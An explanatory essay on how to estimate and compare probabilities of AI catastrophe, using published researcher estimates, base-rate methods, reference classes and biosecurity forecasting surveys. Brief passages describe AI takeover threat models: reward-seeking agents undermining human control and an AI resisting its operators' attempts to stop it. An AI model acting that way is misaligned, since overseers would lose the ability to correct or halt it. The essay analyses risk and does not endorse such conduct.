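# Estimating and communicating small and conditional probabilities of AI catastrophe

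## What a risk estimate has to specify

An estimate of AI catastrophe is a probability that artificial intelligence will cause very large loss of life, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. AI researchers, company executives and forecasters produce such estimates. No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so the figures rest mostly on judgement. Many are also conditional, for instance on AI progress becoming very fast. Such a probability is informally called p(doom), but people use the term for different outcomes. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, explained that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. The answers Scribner collected range from 99.99%, given by the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, to the view of Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, that doom is much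 less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

### The statements of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. He wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), publicly agreed with Coxon and gave a number. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes him: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade".

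The next day Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, announced that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit board. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) discusses superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Christiano expects that if "we" build it without more robust alignment, humanity will permanently lose control of it, and then most people could die.

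The three men were worried about much the same thing, but their statements are hard to compare. To compare them, a reader has to know the event, the time window, and any condition each statement refers to, as well as whose judgement it is and what that judgement is based on.

Hubinger's estimate is for the death of all humans, a clearly defined event. Christiano's is for permanent loss of control, with mass death as a possible result. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" in a post quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, and the words in brackets widen the event by an unknown amount. A wider event is always at least as probable as a narrower one inside it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* gives Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's estimate as 10% to 20% for extinction and Anthropic chief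 executive Dario Amodei's as 25% for things going "really, really badly", so it is unclear which of them is more worried.

Hubinger's time window, the "next decade", runs to September 2036, while Coxon's "end of the decade" is at most about four years away. Christiano's conditional sentence has no date. Journalists mixed these up within days. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* gives Hubinger's window correctly in the body, but the summary at the top moves his 10% to "this decade". Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, attached Hubinger's number to Coxon's name and date. Neither man had made that estimate. Coxon was reporting what other people believe and gave no probability.

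Hubinger attached no condition, so his figure is an average over every way the decade might go, including those in which nobody builds superintelligence. In a follow-up he called the risk from current models "low" and said his worry was superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems). If nearly all of his 10% comes from futures with superintelligence, his probability of extinction *given* superintelligence must be above 10%. How far above depends on how likely he thinks superintelligence is, and the posts the press quoted don't give that probability. Christiano's sentence has a condition, but it gives no probability for that condition and only the word "expect" for what follows from it. A footnote to the same post gives all-things-considered probabilities of 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. Axios quoted the conditional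 sentence without the footnote.

As the basis for his estimate, Hubinger pointed to the lack of a plan for aligning superintelligence, but MyJoyOnline noted that he did not spell out how AI would wipe people out. Christiano argued that automated AI research could speed up progress enormously, that developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, and that such agents may come to undermine human control to get it. He separated this argument from the footnote's numbers, which he called subjective beliefs and not the output of a model. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, a set of lectures from November, Christiano (2026) added that there is also no reference class of past cases to consult.

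### One person, many numbers

Christiano's figures range from 4% to 50%, which shows how much the specification matters. Two are older, one from the podcast AXRP (2021) and one from an interview reported by Fortune (2023). He gave several more in November 2026, in the lectures, in a conversation with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), and in a remark quoted in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026).

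| Source | Figure | Event | Window | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AXRP, 2021 | 10–20% | Expected loss of human potential | None given | None |
| Fortune, 2023 | Maybe 50% | "Doom" | Shortly after human-level AI | Human-level AI exists |
| Christiano, September 2026 | 4% and 15% | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | One year and three years | None |
| Christiano, November 2026 | "Coin flip" | AI takeover | Three years, from the lecture's opening claim | Developers build AI the fastest and easiest way |
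| Patel, November 2026 | Nearer 10% than 1% | AI takeover | One year | None |
| Wilkins, November 2026 | Maybe 20% | Death, enslavement or collateral damage that ends normal life | One year | None |

These figures don't show that Christiano changed his mind over five years, though he may well have. The 20% covers a wider event than the 10%. The 4% and "nearer 10% than 1%" are compatible if "nearer" means nearer in proportion. The 2021 figure is an expected loss rather than strictly a probability: it is the probability of a failure multiplied by how much the failure destroys. The interviewer asked whether the 10% to 20% was conditional on alignment having failed. Christiano said it was not, and that if alignment failed as badly as possible the loss would be close to 100%. The probability of failure would be nearly equal to the expected loss if every failure were that bad, and is higher than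 the expected loss if some failures are milder.

The one-in-two figure is the easiest to misuse. In the lecture, it was the chance of takeover if developers rushed, and Christiano said he hoped the real probability was much lower because they would not. Wilkins left out that condition and treated the figure as a best case, opening with the claim that a coin toss may be the best odds available for averting a takeover in the next year or so.

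### Base rates, conditions and comparisons

These quantities are easier to see with events that can be counted. Suppose an insurer follows 10,000 factories for a year and 30 of them have a serious fire. The base rate is how often a given kind of event happens in a defined group and period, before considering anything specific to the present case. Here it is 3 in 1,000 per year, or 0.3%. The insurer's factories are the reference class, the set of cases used to calculate the base rate.

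Now suppose that 1,000 of the factories have old wiring, and that 15 of the 30 fires broke out in those. For a factory with old wiring, the probability of a fire is 15 in 1,000, or 1.5%. This is a conditional estimate, written P(E|C) and read as "the probability of E given C", where E is the event and C is the background condition, a known or supposed fact that changes the probability. For the other 9,000 factories, the probability is 15 in 9,000, or about 0.17%. All of these figures are absolute risks, meaning the probabilities themselves.

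The risk ratio divides one absolute risk by another, and the risk difference subtracts one from the other. Factories with old wiring have 9 times the fire risk of factories without it, a difference of about 1.3 percentage points, or 13 extra fires per 1,000 factories. Compared with the base rate for all factories, the ratio is only 5 and the difference 1.2 points. Both ratios are correct, so a ratio is of little use until its author names the baseline. A ratio also doesn't show how large the risk is, since nine times one in a million is still only nine in a million.

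The law of total probability connects conditional estimates to the unconditional one:

P(E) = P(E|C) × P(C) + P(E|not C) × P(not C)

A tenth of the factories have old wiring, so P(C) is 0.1. The first term is 1.5% × 0.1 = 0.15%, and the second is 0.17% × 0.9, which is also about 0.15%. They add up to the overall 0.3%. The unconditional estimate is a weighted average of the two conditional ones, so it always lies between them. Someone who puts the probability of doom at 50% with superintelligence and nearly zero without it could have an overall p(doom) anywhere from nearly zero to 50%.

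Swapping the two sides of the bar gives a different probability. P(E|C), the chance of fire given old wiring, is 1.5%. P(C|E), the chance that a factory had old wiring given that it burned, is 15 out of 30, or 50%. Bayes' rule, P(C|E) = P(E|C) × P(C) / P(E), converts one into the other, here as 0.015 × 0.1 / 0.003 = 0.5. People easily confuse the two when they talk about AI. Even if any AI takeover would almost certainly follow a period of very fast progress, such a period may still be unlikely to lead to a takeover.

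### From yearly to cumulative risk

A yearly risk and a risk over several years are also easy to confuse. If the probability of an event in one year is p, the chance of getting through that year without it is 1 − p. The chance of getting through n years is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the cumulative risk, the probability of at least one event in n years, is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A risk of 0.3% a year comes to about 3% over ten years and 14% over fifty. A risk of 1.5% a year comes to about 14% and 53% over the same periods. Multiplying the yearly risk by the number of years is accurate enough when the total is small (ten times 0.3% is 3%), but it overstates larger totals (fifty times 1.5% is 75%). The ratio between the two risks also shrinks, from 5 over one year to about 3.8 over fifty, because a probability cannot rise above 100%.

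The formula holds only if the yearly risk is constant and the years are independent, meaning that a year without a catastrophe doesn't change the risk in the next. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI. Hubinger's 10% would be just over 1% a year if spread evenly over ten years, or about 2.6% a year if spread over the roughly four years left in this decade, as in the Los Angeles Times summary. But Hubinger thinks that current models pose little risk, so his yearly figure presumably starts low and rises. Christiano's two numbers also suggest a rising risk. A constant 4% a year gives only about 11.5% over three years, so to reach 15%, the risk in the second and third years has to average nearly 6%. He warned that the figures are imprecise, so the exact rate of increase means little, but he said in November that much of the risk lies beyond the first six to twelve months.

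Independence fails in a less obvious way when nobody knows what the yearly risk is. A forecaster might think it equally likely that the true risk is zero or 3% a year. The risk over fifty years is then equally likely to be zero or 78%, so the forecaster's estimate should be 39%. Applying the formula to the average yearly risk of 1.5% would give 53%. That is too high because each year without a catastrophe makes the zero-risk case more likely, which lowers the risk the forecaster should expect in later years.

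### What "if anyone builds it" leaves open

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a book in 2025 whose title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional claim. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025), an essay they co-wrote, states more carefully that if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like the field's current understanding or methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. In the notation above, the claim is that P(E|C) is high, which leaves open how likely C is.

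To get an unconditional figure from it, a reader also needs the probability that somebody builds superintelligence by a given date with methods no better than today's. (The formula's second term, the risk of extinction from AI in all other futures, is probably small if the book is right about where the danger lies.) In *The Problem* (2024), MIRI says it would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. That suggests a high P(C) if nobody intervenes. But Bensinger and colleagues also hold that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert catastrophe, which here mostly means making C false. A person could therefore fully accept the title's claim and still have a low p(doom), because they expect governments to stop the work or the technology to take a century.

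Informed people disagree widely about P(C). Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, asked the AI researchers Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo about an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the probability at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. This event can stand in for the book's condition, though the two don't match exactly. If P(E|C) is 90%, a figure chosen only for the arithmetic, and we ignore the small second term, Erdil's estimate gives an unconditional risk of about 18% and Kokotajlo's gives more than 45%.

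Multiplying the probability of an event by the probability of catastrophe works only if the second probability assumes that the event happens. This is easy to get wrong with published figures. Christiano told Patel that there was perhaps a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. He also put the overall chance of a takeover at about 50% if developers rush. That 50% already allows for the possibility that superintelligence does not arrive in time, so multiplying the two figures to get a 17% chance of takeover would count that possibility twice.

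Two people with opposite views can also give the same p(doom). One might put superintelligence at 20% and extinction given superintelligence at 90%, and the other might put them at 60% and 30%. Both arrive at 18%. If superintelligence became certain and nothing else changed, the first person's figure would rise to 90% and the second's to 30%.

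## Finding a base rate for an event that has never happened

The observed frequency of AI catastrophe is zero, but a base rate of exactly zero could never rise, because Bayes' rule multiplies it by the evidence. Some people still start from zero. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that any estimate of the threat from technology should start there because humans have never gone extinct. A short record without a catastrophe is also only weak evidence that the risk is low. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) made this point to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when keyhole surgery was booming and some surgeons were reporting no deaths.

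Narayanan and Kapoor say in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that AI extinction has no reference class, and Christiano holds the same view. Certainly, no past event is of the same kind, but forecasters who want a starting figure can calculate one from how long the world has gone without an AI catastrophe, or borrow one from events that resemble AI catastrophe in some respect.

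### Laplace's rule and the rule of three

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. His rule of succession assumes that an event has the same unknown probability p in every period, and that before any observations all values of p from 0 to 1 are equally likely. Each period without the event makes the high values less plausible. After n such periods, the probability of the event in the next one is

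1/(n + 2)

Under Laplace's rule of succession, if an event has not happened in n years, the probability that it happens next year is 1/(n + 2). After eight years without the event, the probability is 1 in 10. This is the frequency we would get by adding two imaginary years to the record, one with the event and one without. The probability that the event happens at least once in the next t years is t/(n + t + 1).

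The "rule of three" gives an upper bound on the probability p of an event that has not happened in n trials. The chance of n trials without the event is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, which is accurate enough when n is above 30. If a surgeon has performed 100 operations without a death, the 95% upper confidence bound on the death rate is about 3%.

That 3% is an upper bound on the death rate, not an estimate of it. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, illustrate the difference with a dye that radiologists inject before a scan. The old dye causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and a new one has caused none in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new dye, twelve times the old dye's risk, even though the only evidence about the new dye is favourable. They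 instead started from the belief that the new dye was probably about as risky as the old one and very unlikely to be more than five times as risky. After 167 patients without a serious reaction, they estimated the next patient's risk of one at 0.022%.

Using the upper bound as an estimate can make a danger look smaller. Casey, a newborn, was the first to test positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 correct negatives. If the test's false-positive rate is set at the supposedly cautious upper bound of 3 in 13,000, Casey's chance of having the disorder is 1.8%. With the estimate that Winkler and colleagues thought best supported, 1 in 14,000, it is 5.3%.

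### Seventy years or four

AI research is usually dated from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. Seventy years have passed without an AI catastrophe, so Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1 in 72 for the next year. Someone could argue that only systems since ChatGPT, released at the end of 2022, are relevant. That leaves four years, and the rule gives 1 in 6. Over the next ten years, the probabilities are 12% using the longer record and 67% using the shorter one. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 4% a year for the longer record. It gives 75% for the shorter one, but four years is far too few for the approximation. The exact bound is 53%.

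The unit of time matters too, as Sevilla and Erdil (2022) showed in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*. Suppose a region has had no earthquake for a decade. If the decade counts as one trial, Laplace's rule gives a 2/3 chance of another decade without one, but if it counts as ten one-year trials, the chance is 11/21. Their corrected formula gives the chance that the next t years pass without the event as 1/(1 + t/T), where T is the number of years it has not happened so far. The result no longer depends on the unit of time, but it still depends on the start date. For AI, a 70-year record gives a risk of 1 in 71 for the next year, and a 4-year record gives 1 in 5. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule, like Laplace's, does badly when the record is short and there was reason to expect a long wait.

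Neither 1 in 72 nor 1 in 6 should be reported as an estimate of the risk. Both come mostly from the assumption that every value of p was equally likely at the start, which puts the chance of catastrophe in the first year at 50%. The Jeffreys prior, an equally defensible neutral assumption, gives 1 in 142 and 1 in 10 from the same records. The formula also doesn't depend on what the event is, so it gives the same answer for AI killing a million people as for AI killing everyone. If at most one of seven different catastrophes could happen next year, the formula would still give each a probability of 1 in 6, and the total would be more than 1. The yearly chance has probably not been constant either, since the programs of 1956 could not have killed many people.

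Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, faced the same difficulty in forecasting the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a person. Laplace's rule, applied from 1956, implied a 91% chance of AGI within the first ten years of research. Davidson instead chose the first year's probability by judgement and lowered it with each year that passed without AGI. In the simplest version, if the first year's probability is 1/N, the next year's probability after n years without AGI is 1/(N + n). Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2.

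For AGI, Davidson preferred an N of about 300. Borrowing that number for catastrophe, only to illustrate the arithmetic, gives 1 in 370 when counting from 1956 and 1 in 304 when counting from 2022. The start date now makes little difference, but the choice of N still matters, since an N of 1,000 makes both answers close to 1 in 1,000. Seventy years without a catastrophe are weak evidence about a risk that was small to begin with, so N has to be based on other evidence, and Davidson used reference classes.

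### Which past cases resemble an AI catastrophe

One candidate reference class is the extinction of other species. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* gives a background rate of 2 extinctions per 10,000 species per century, or 0.02%. It also presents a thought experiment in which the vertebrates now close to extinction are gone by 2050. The rate since 1900 would then be 117 times the background rate, or about 2.4% per century. This class seems apt to people who think advanced AI would relate to humans roughly as humans relate to other animals. That comparison is disputed, and the choice between the two rates depends on it. Humans are also far more numerous and widespread than most animals that people have wiped out.

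A narrower version uses only other human species, which had to compete with *Homo sapiens* for much the same resources. A reader proposed it in the discussion of *AGI catastrophe and takeover*. The reply was that its base rate is very unclear but probably close to the rate for species in general.

One advantage of technological accidents as a reference class is that people caused them with machines they thought they controlled. The gas leak at Bhopal in 1984 killed thousands, and the collapse of the Banqiao dam in 1975 killed at least tens of thousands. No industrial accident is known to have killed a million people, which suggests a low rate for AI disasters of that size. But if the Covid virus escaped from a laboratory, which is still disputed, the count rises from zero to one, and the estimated rate rises substantially. The bigger weakness of this class is that an AI system working against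 its operators might respond to their attempts to stop it, while a leak or a flood spreads by physical laws and eventually ends.

Past wars and pandemics provide base rates for events that kill many people. *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes* counts 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, a rate of about 2% a year. All were epidemics, wars or famines. For events killing 10%, the rate is 0.2% a year, or about one event in five centuries. Samotsvety, a forecasting group, used a lower threshold of a million deaths in a single year and counted four such pandemics in the past century. That rate gives a 33.5% chance of at least one in the next decade, which its forecasters lowered to 22%, partly because medicine has improved.

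These rates are useful if AI would cause harm by making wars or engineered diseases more likely, because they give the baseline that AI would raise. They are less useful for an AI takeover, which doesn't much resemble any war or plague. The Samotsvety forecasters' own probabilities that AI would cause a million deaths in a year within the decade ranged from 1% to 40%, so the historical counts evidently hadn't brought them to agreement.

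Sceptics often prefer to use failed predictions of catastrophe as the reference class. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) recall in *Extinction of the human species* the fear 50 years ago that population growth would cause civilisation to collapse. Research now suggests that the population will peak this century. Another fear was that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. Published estimates of the probability for one collider ranged from 1 in 50 million to 1 in 100,000.

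No prediction of human extinction by technology has come true, but this is only weak evidence that the probability for AI is low. Nobody would have survived to record a correct prediction, and even thirty failures would, by the rule of three, be compatible with one such prediction in ten being right. The reason a prediction failed also matters. Physicists could argue that colliders would not destroy the Earth because cosmic rays have collided at much higher energies for billions of years without doing so, but there is no comparable natural record for superintelligent AI.

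Freitas Groff (2023) combined reference classes in several ways in *AI Reference Classes*. The resulting estimates of the probability that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages between about 0.03% and 4%. Estimates of the share of present human resources that AGI would come to control ranged from 5% to 60%. The gap between the two results is a reason to define the event before looking for precedents, since a class that helps estimate loss of control may be of little use for estimating extinction.

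### The record of human survival

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, a much longer record than the seventy years of AI research. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used that record to put an upper limit on the risk of extinction from all natural causes together, including unknown ones. If the yearly extinction rate is μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). A rate of 1 in 14,000 a year would make 200,000 years of survival a one-in-a-million event, so they rule out higher rates with near certainty. A rate of 1 in 87,000 would give survival a 10% chance, so they hold that lower limit with only modest confidence. Counting the two million years of the genus *Homo* lowers the second limit to 1 in 870,000.

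Estimates of natural extinction risk based on humanity's long survival may suffer from survivorship bias. Only a species that has survived can study its own history, so perhaps natural extinction is common and humans were lucky. If developing science always takes 200,000 years, then every species that dates its own fossils will find that it has survived at least that long, however dangerous its world was.

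Snyder-Beattie and colleagues answered with four models of how long a species takes to become capable of such a study. When chance affects the timing, the length of a species' record is still evidence about its extinction rate. Suppose a species typically dies out within 1,000 years, while science takes a million years on average. The few species that reach science will be those that got there exceptionally early, after about 1,000 years, so they will see a short record. Humans see a long record, which is evidence against such a high extinction rate. In the simplest model, the bias weakens the limits by less than a factor of two, however long science takes on average.

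The answer fails if the delay is fixed or nearly fixed. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think such a delay is implausible, partly because people in some parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe. They also checked the limits against evidence that depends much less on human survival. The highest fossil-based rate they cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about a 1 in 560,000 chance of extinction per year for one species.

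The argument looks sound for natural hazards such as asteroids, but it applies only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen. Nearly all of those 200,000 years passed without computers, so surviving them is no evidence about AI. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues make the same point about nuclear weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand would end humanity, the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their near-certain upper limit on the yearly risk from all natural causes combined.

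### Extrapolating from smaller harms

Minor accidents are common enough to count, and a forecaster can try to use their pattern to estimate the probability of disasters that have never happened. Insurers do something similar with floods. This is difficult because such losses are often heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability falls slowly as the size grows and a few huge events cause much of the total damage. In a common model, the frequency of events larger than x is proportional to x^(−α). When α is 1, events larger than 10x are one-tenth as frequent as events larger than x.

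Suppose that ten AI accidents a year each killed ten people or more. A catastrophe killing a billion would be 100 million times that threshold. Under the model, its frequency would be 1 in 10 million a year if α is 1, and 1 in 1,000 if α is 0.5. In a single year of data, the only visible difference between the two cases might be whether one or three of the ten accidents killed at least a hundred people.

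Extending the curve from historical death tolls gives too high a rate of extinction. In *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*, events that kill 10% of humanity are a tenth as frequent as those that kill 1%, which fits an α of 1. Extending that pattern by another factor of ten gives a 0.02% chance per year, or 1 in 5,000, of an event that kills everyone. That is nearly three times the highest rate compatible with humanity's long survival, even though humanity has long faced disease, famine and fighting. The pattern must change somewhere before extinction, but a forecaster who had data only on the smaller events could not tell where.

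Rare events are hard to estimate even for physical hazards with good measurements. Samotsvety compared methods for estimating the chance of a solar storm as large as the one of 1859. David Roodman had fitted a curve to recent, smaller storms and found a probability of 0.7% per decade, with a range reaching 11.9%. A version of Laplace's rule gave 11.3%, and reconstructions of older storms gave 6.4%. The chance that such a storm would kill a million people was even harder to estimate, and the forecasters could not say whether it was nearer 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000. For AI, the small accidents may not even come from the same process as the catastrophe. A record of chatbots giving dangerous advice is weak evidence about whether a more capable system would try to escape human control.

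### Using several classes at once

Davidson's method for AGI carries over reasonably well to catastrophe. The forecaster lists several reference classes, derives a probability or a limit from each, and weights them by how relevant they seem. Before weighting them, the forecaster has to convert the figures to the same event and the same number of years, which can take some work when one class counts extinctions per century and another counts years with a million deaths. The weights are judgements that nobody can yet check against results. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that even forecasts of AGI's arrival lack resolved cases to calibrate against.

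The forecaster should report the whole spread of estimates, because an average can depend mostly on one reference class. For example, if three equally weighted classes give probabilities of 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 6, the average is 5.9%, and the last class accounts for 94% of it. (The outer two are the ends of Freitas Groff's range, and the middle one is invented.) Without the last class, the average is 0.5%. Anyone who reports the 5.9% should say which class it depends on and why that class deserves a third of the weight.

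## Working out how much a known condition raises the risk

The insurer in the factory example could count fires to work out how much old wiring raises the risk. Nobody can count AI catastrophes, so forecasters estimate the risk twice, once as things stand and once assuming some condition holds, and compare the two estimates.

### A survey about AI and epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, did this for biological risk in 2025. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (generalists with a strong record in geopolitical forecasting tournaments). Its paper, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, reports that 78% of the experts had a doctorate and 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

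The participants first estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, then estimated it again under each of thirteen scenarios about what large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, might be able to do. In one scenario, an LLM matches the best of five teams of virologists early in 2026 on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting experiments. In another, AI enables half of all non-experts to synthesise living influenza virus.

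For the influenza scenario, the experts also estimated what the risk would be if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety rules) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

| Scenario | Median expert's risk for 2028 | Ratio to baseline | Difference from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No condition (baseline) | 0.3% | 1 | 0 |
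| AI matches a top virology team on the test | 1.5% | 5 | 12 in 1,000 |
| AI lets half of non-experts synthesise influenza | 1.25% | About 4 | 9.5 in 1,000 |
| The same, with safeguards and DNA-order screening | 0.4% | 1.3 | 1 in 1,000 |

The test result raises the annual risk fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.5%, an increase of 1.2 percentage points. Even then, there is a 98.5% chance that 2028 passes without such an epidemic. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

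The experts' median estimate is slightly lower for the influenza scenario than for the test scenario, even though a crowd of people who can make a virus seems more dangerous than a model that can answer questions about making one. The gap is small enough to be noise, but it could also mean that the experts took a high test score as a sign that AI would have many other dangerous abilities.

The table probably understates how much the safeguards would reduce the risk. The 1.25% is an unconditional estimate, so it should already include some chance that governments and companies adopt them. If the experts put that chance at 25%, their estimate of the risk without the safeguards must be about 1.53%, because 0.25 × 0.4% + 0.75 × 1.53% = 1.25%.

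### Checking that the figures fit together

The 0.3% has no condition attached, so it already includes some chance that an LLM would match the virologists by early 2026. This limits how likely the experts can have thought that was. In the law of total probability, the contribution from the futures where the condition holds cannot exceed the total:

1.5% × P(C) ≤ 0.3%, so P(C) ≤ 20%

P(C) must be below 20%, because it would equal 20% only if the risk were zero when the condition fails. The risk can't be zero, since a laboratory leak could start an epidemic without any help from AI, and a model that passed the test in late 2026, too late to meet the condition, might still help someone start one in 2028. If the risk without the condition is 0.2%, P(C) is about 8%.

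Once a forecaster has settled on P(C), the same equation gives the risk without the condition. If P(C) is 10%, that risk is about 0.17%. The numbers are then the same as for the factories with old wiring, and the epidemic is 9 times as likely with the test result as without it.

The experts' other answers are consistent with this. Most of them expected AI to match the top virology team only after 2030, which fits a probability well under 20% for early 2026. Anyone who put that probability at 50% would have to raise the baseline risk from 0.3% to at least 0.75% or lower the conditional risk from 1.5% to at most 0.6%.

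Strictly, the check applies only to a single person's answers. The 0.3% and the 1.5% are medians, and the person who gave the middle answer to one question may have given one of the highest or lowest answers to another. Each of the three invented forecasters below is consistent.

| Forecaster | P(C) | Risk if C | Risk if not C | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
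| Ben | 5% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.17% |
| Chloe | 50% | 3% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| Median | 50% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Applying the formula to the medians would give an overall risk of 0.8%, nearly three times the forecasters' actual median. If medians fail the check, an analyst should look at the individual answers before concluding that the group was confused.

### When the condition comes true

Under Bayes' rule, someone who learns that C is true, and nothing else relevant, should adopt their earlier estimate of P(E|C) as their new probability of E. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had matched a top-performing team of virologists on the test. It also outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. By this rule, the median expert's estimate for 2028 should have risen from 0.3% to 1.5%.

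The 0.3% and the 1.5% are both estimates for 2028. The difference between them is how much a forecast for that year should change with the news, not how much the danger rose from 2024 to 2025. TIME's *In the Loop* (2025) nevertheless began by saying that human-caused pandemics could be five times more likely than a year earlier. The experts also hadn't confirmed that they would change their forecasts. They had answered between December 2024 and February 2025, before the news about o3, and TIME noted that the Institute still planned to survey them again.

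The proviso "nothing else relevant" almost never holds in practice. Here, the experts would also have learned that AI passed the test at least five years before most of them expected. Perhaps AI is advancing faster than they thought and the models of 2028 will be more dangerous than they had imagined, in which case the estimate should go above 1.5%. Or perhaps the test was easier for AI than they thought and passing it is poor evidence of dangerous abilities, which would be a reason to stay below 1.5%.

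A later survey suggests that informed people did not raise their estimates to anywhere near 1.5%. The Institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts no earlier than August 2025, months after o3's result (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). Their median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. The event was defined slightly more broadly this time, since it also included an outbreak that caused $1 trillion in damage.

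This was a different panel, so the comparison can't show that any particular person ignored their own conditional forecast, but it is a reason to be cautious with conditional answers that people give in advance. Asking someone to suppose one thing draws their attention to it, so their answer may exaggerate how much it would affect their forecast alongside everything else they know.

### Whether a test score means real help

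The worry is that a model will help an unskilled attacker start an epidemic. Its score on a question-answering test is a marker of that help, not a cause of epidemics, and might rise without any increase in the help.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured the help directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to work, without guidance, on tasks that resemble steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to have access to LLMs and the internet, and the other 76 to have access to the internet only. The LLMs, which included o3, ran without safety classifiers. The condition in the 2025 survey was therefore true for everyone in the LLM group.

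Four people with LLMs (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five people without them (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, but with so few successes the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The LLM users did somewhat better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55% of the other group) and on average got further through the steps of each task. But in the work with DNA, the LLMs often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

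The trial is weak evidence that LLMs give no help. Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to succeed, and at the success rate they observed in the internet group, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After the trial, they pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that LLMs make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. So the data are compatible with no benefit or with more than a doubling, but hardly with a fivefold improvement.

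Some features of the trial also limit what we can infer from it about attackers. The organisers supplied the laboratory and the materials, and nobody had to carry out a project from start to finish. Participants may have used the models poorly, since 40% of the LLM group never uploaded an image. The models are now about eighteen months old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running such trials every six months, and adds that nobody yet knows whether they overstate or understate real-world effects.

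A forecaster can still use the trial by splitting the conditional estimate according to whether a model that passes the test really helps novices. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that such models give substantial help, and puts the risk of an epidemic at 2.3% if they do and 0.3% if they don't. The overall estimate is then 0.6 × 2.3% + 0.4 × 0.3%, or 1.5%. If the trial persuades the forecaster to lower the 60% to 20%, the estimate falls to 0.2 × 2.3% + 0.8 × 0.3%, or 0.7%. These numbers are invented, but they show how the trial can roughly halve the estimate without making real help seem any less dangerous.

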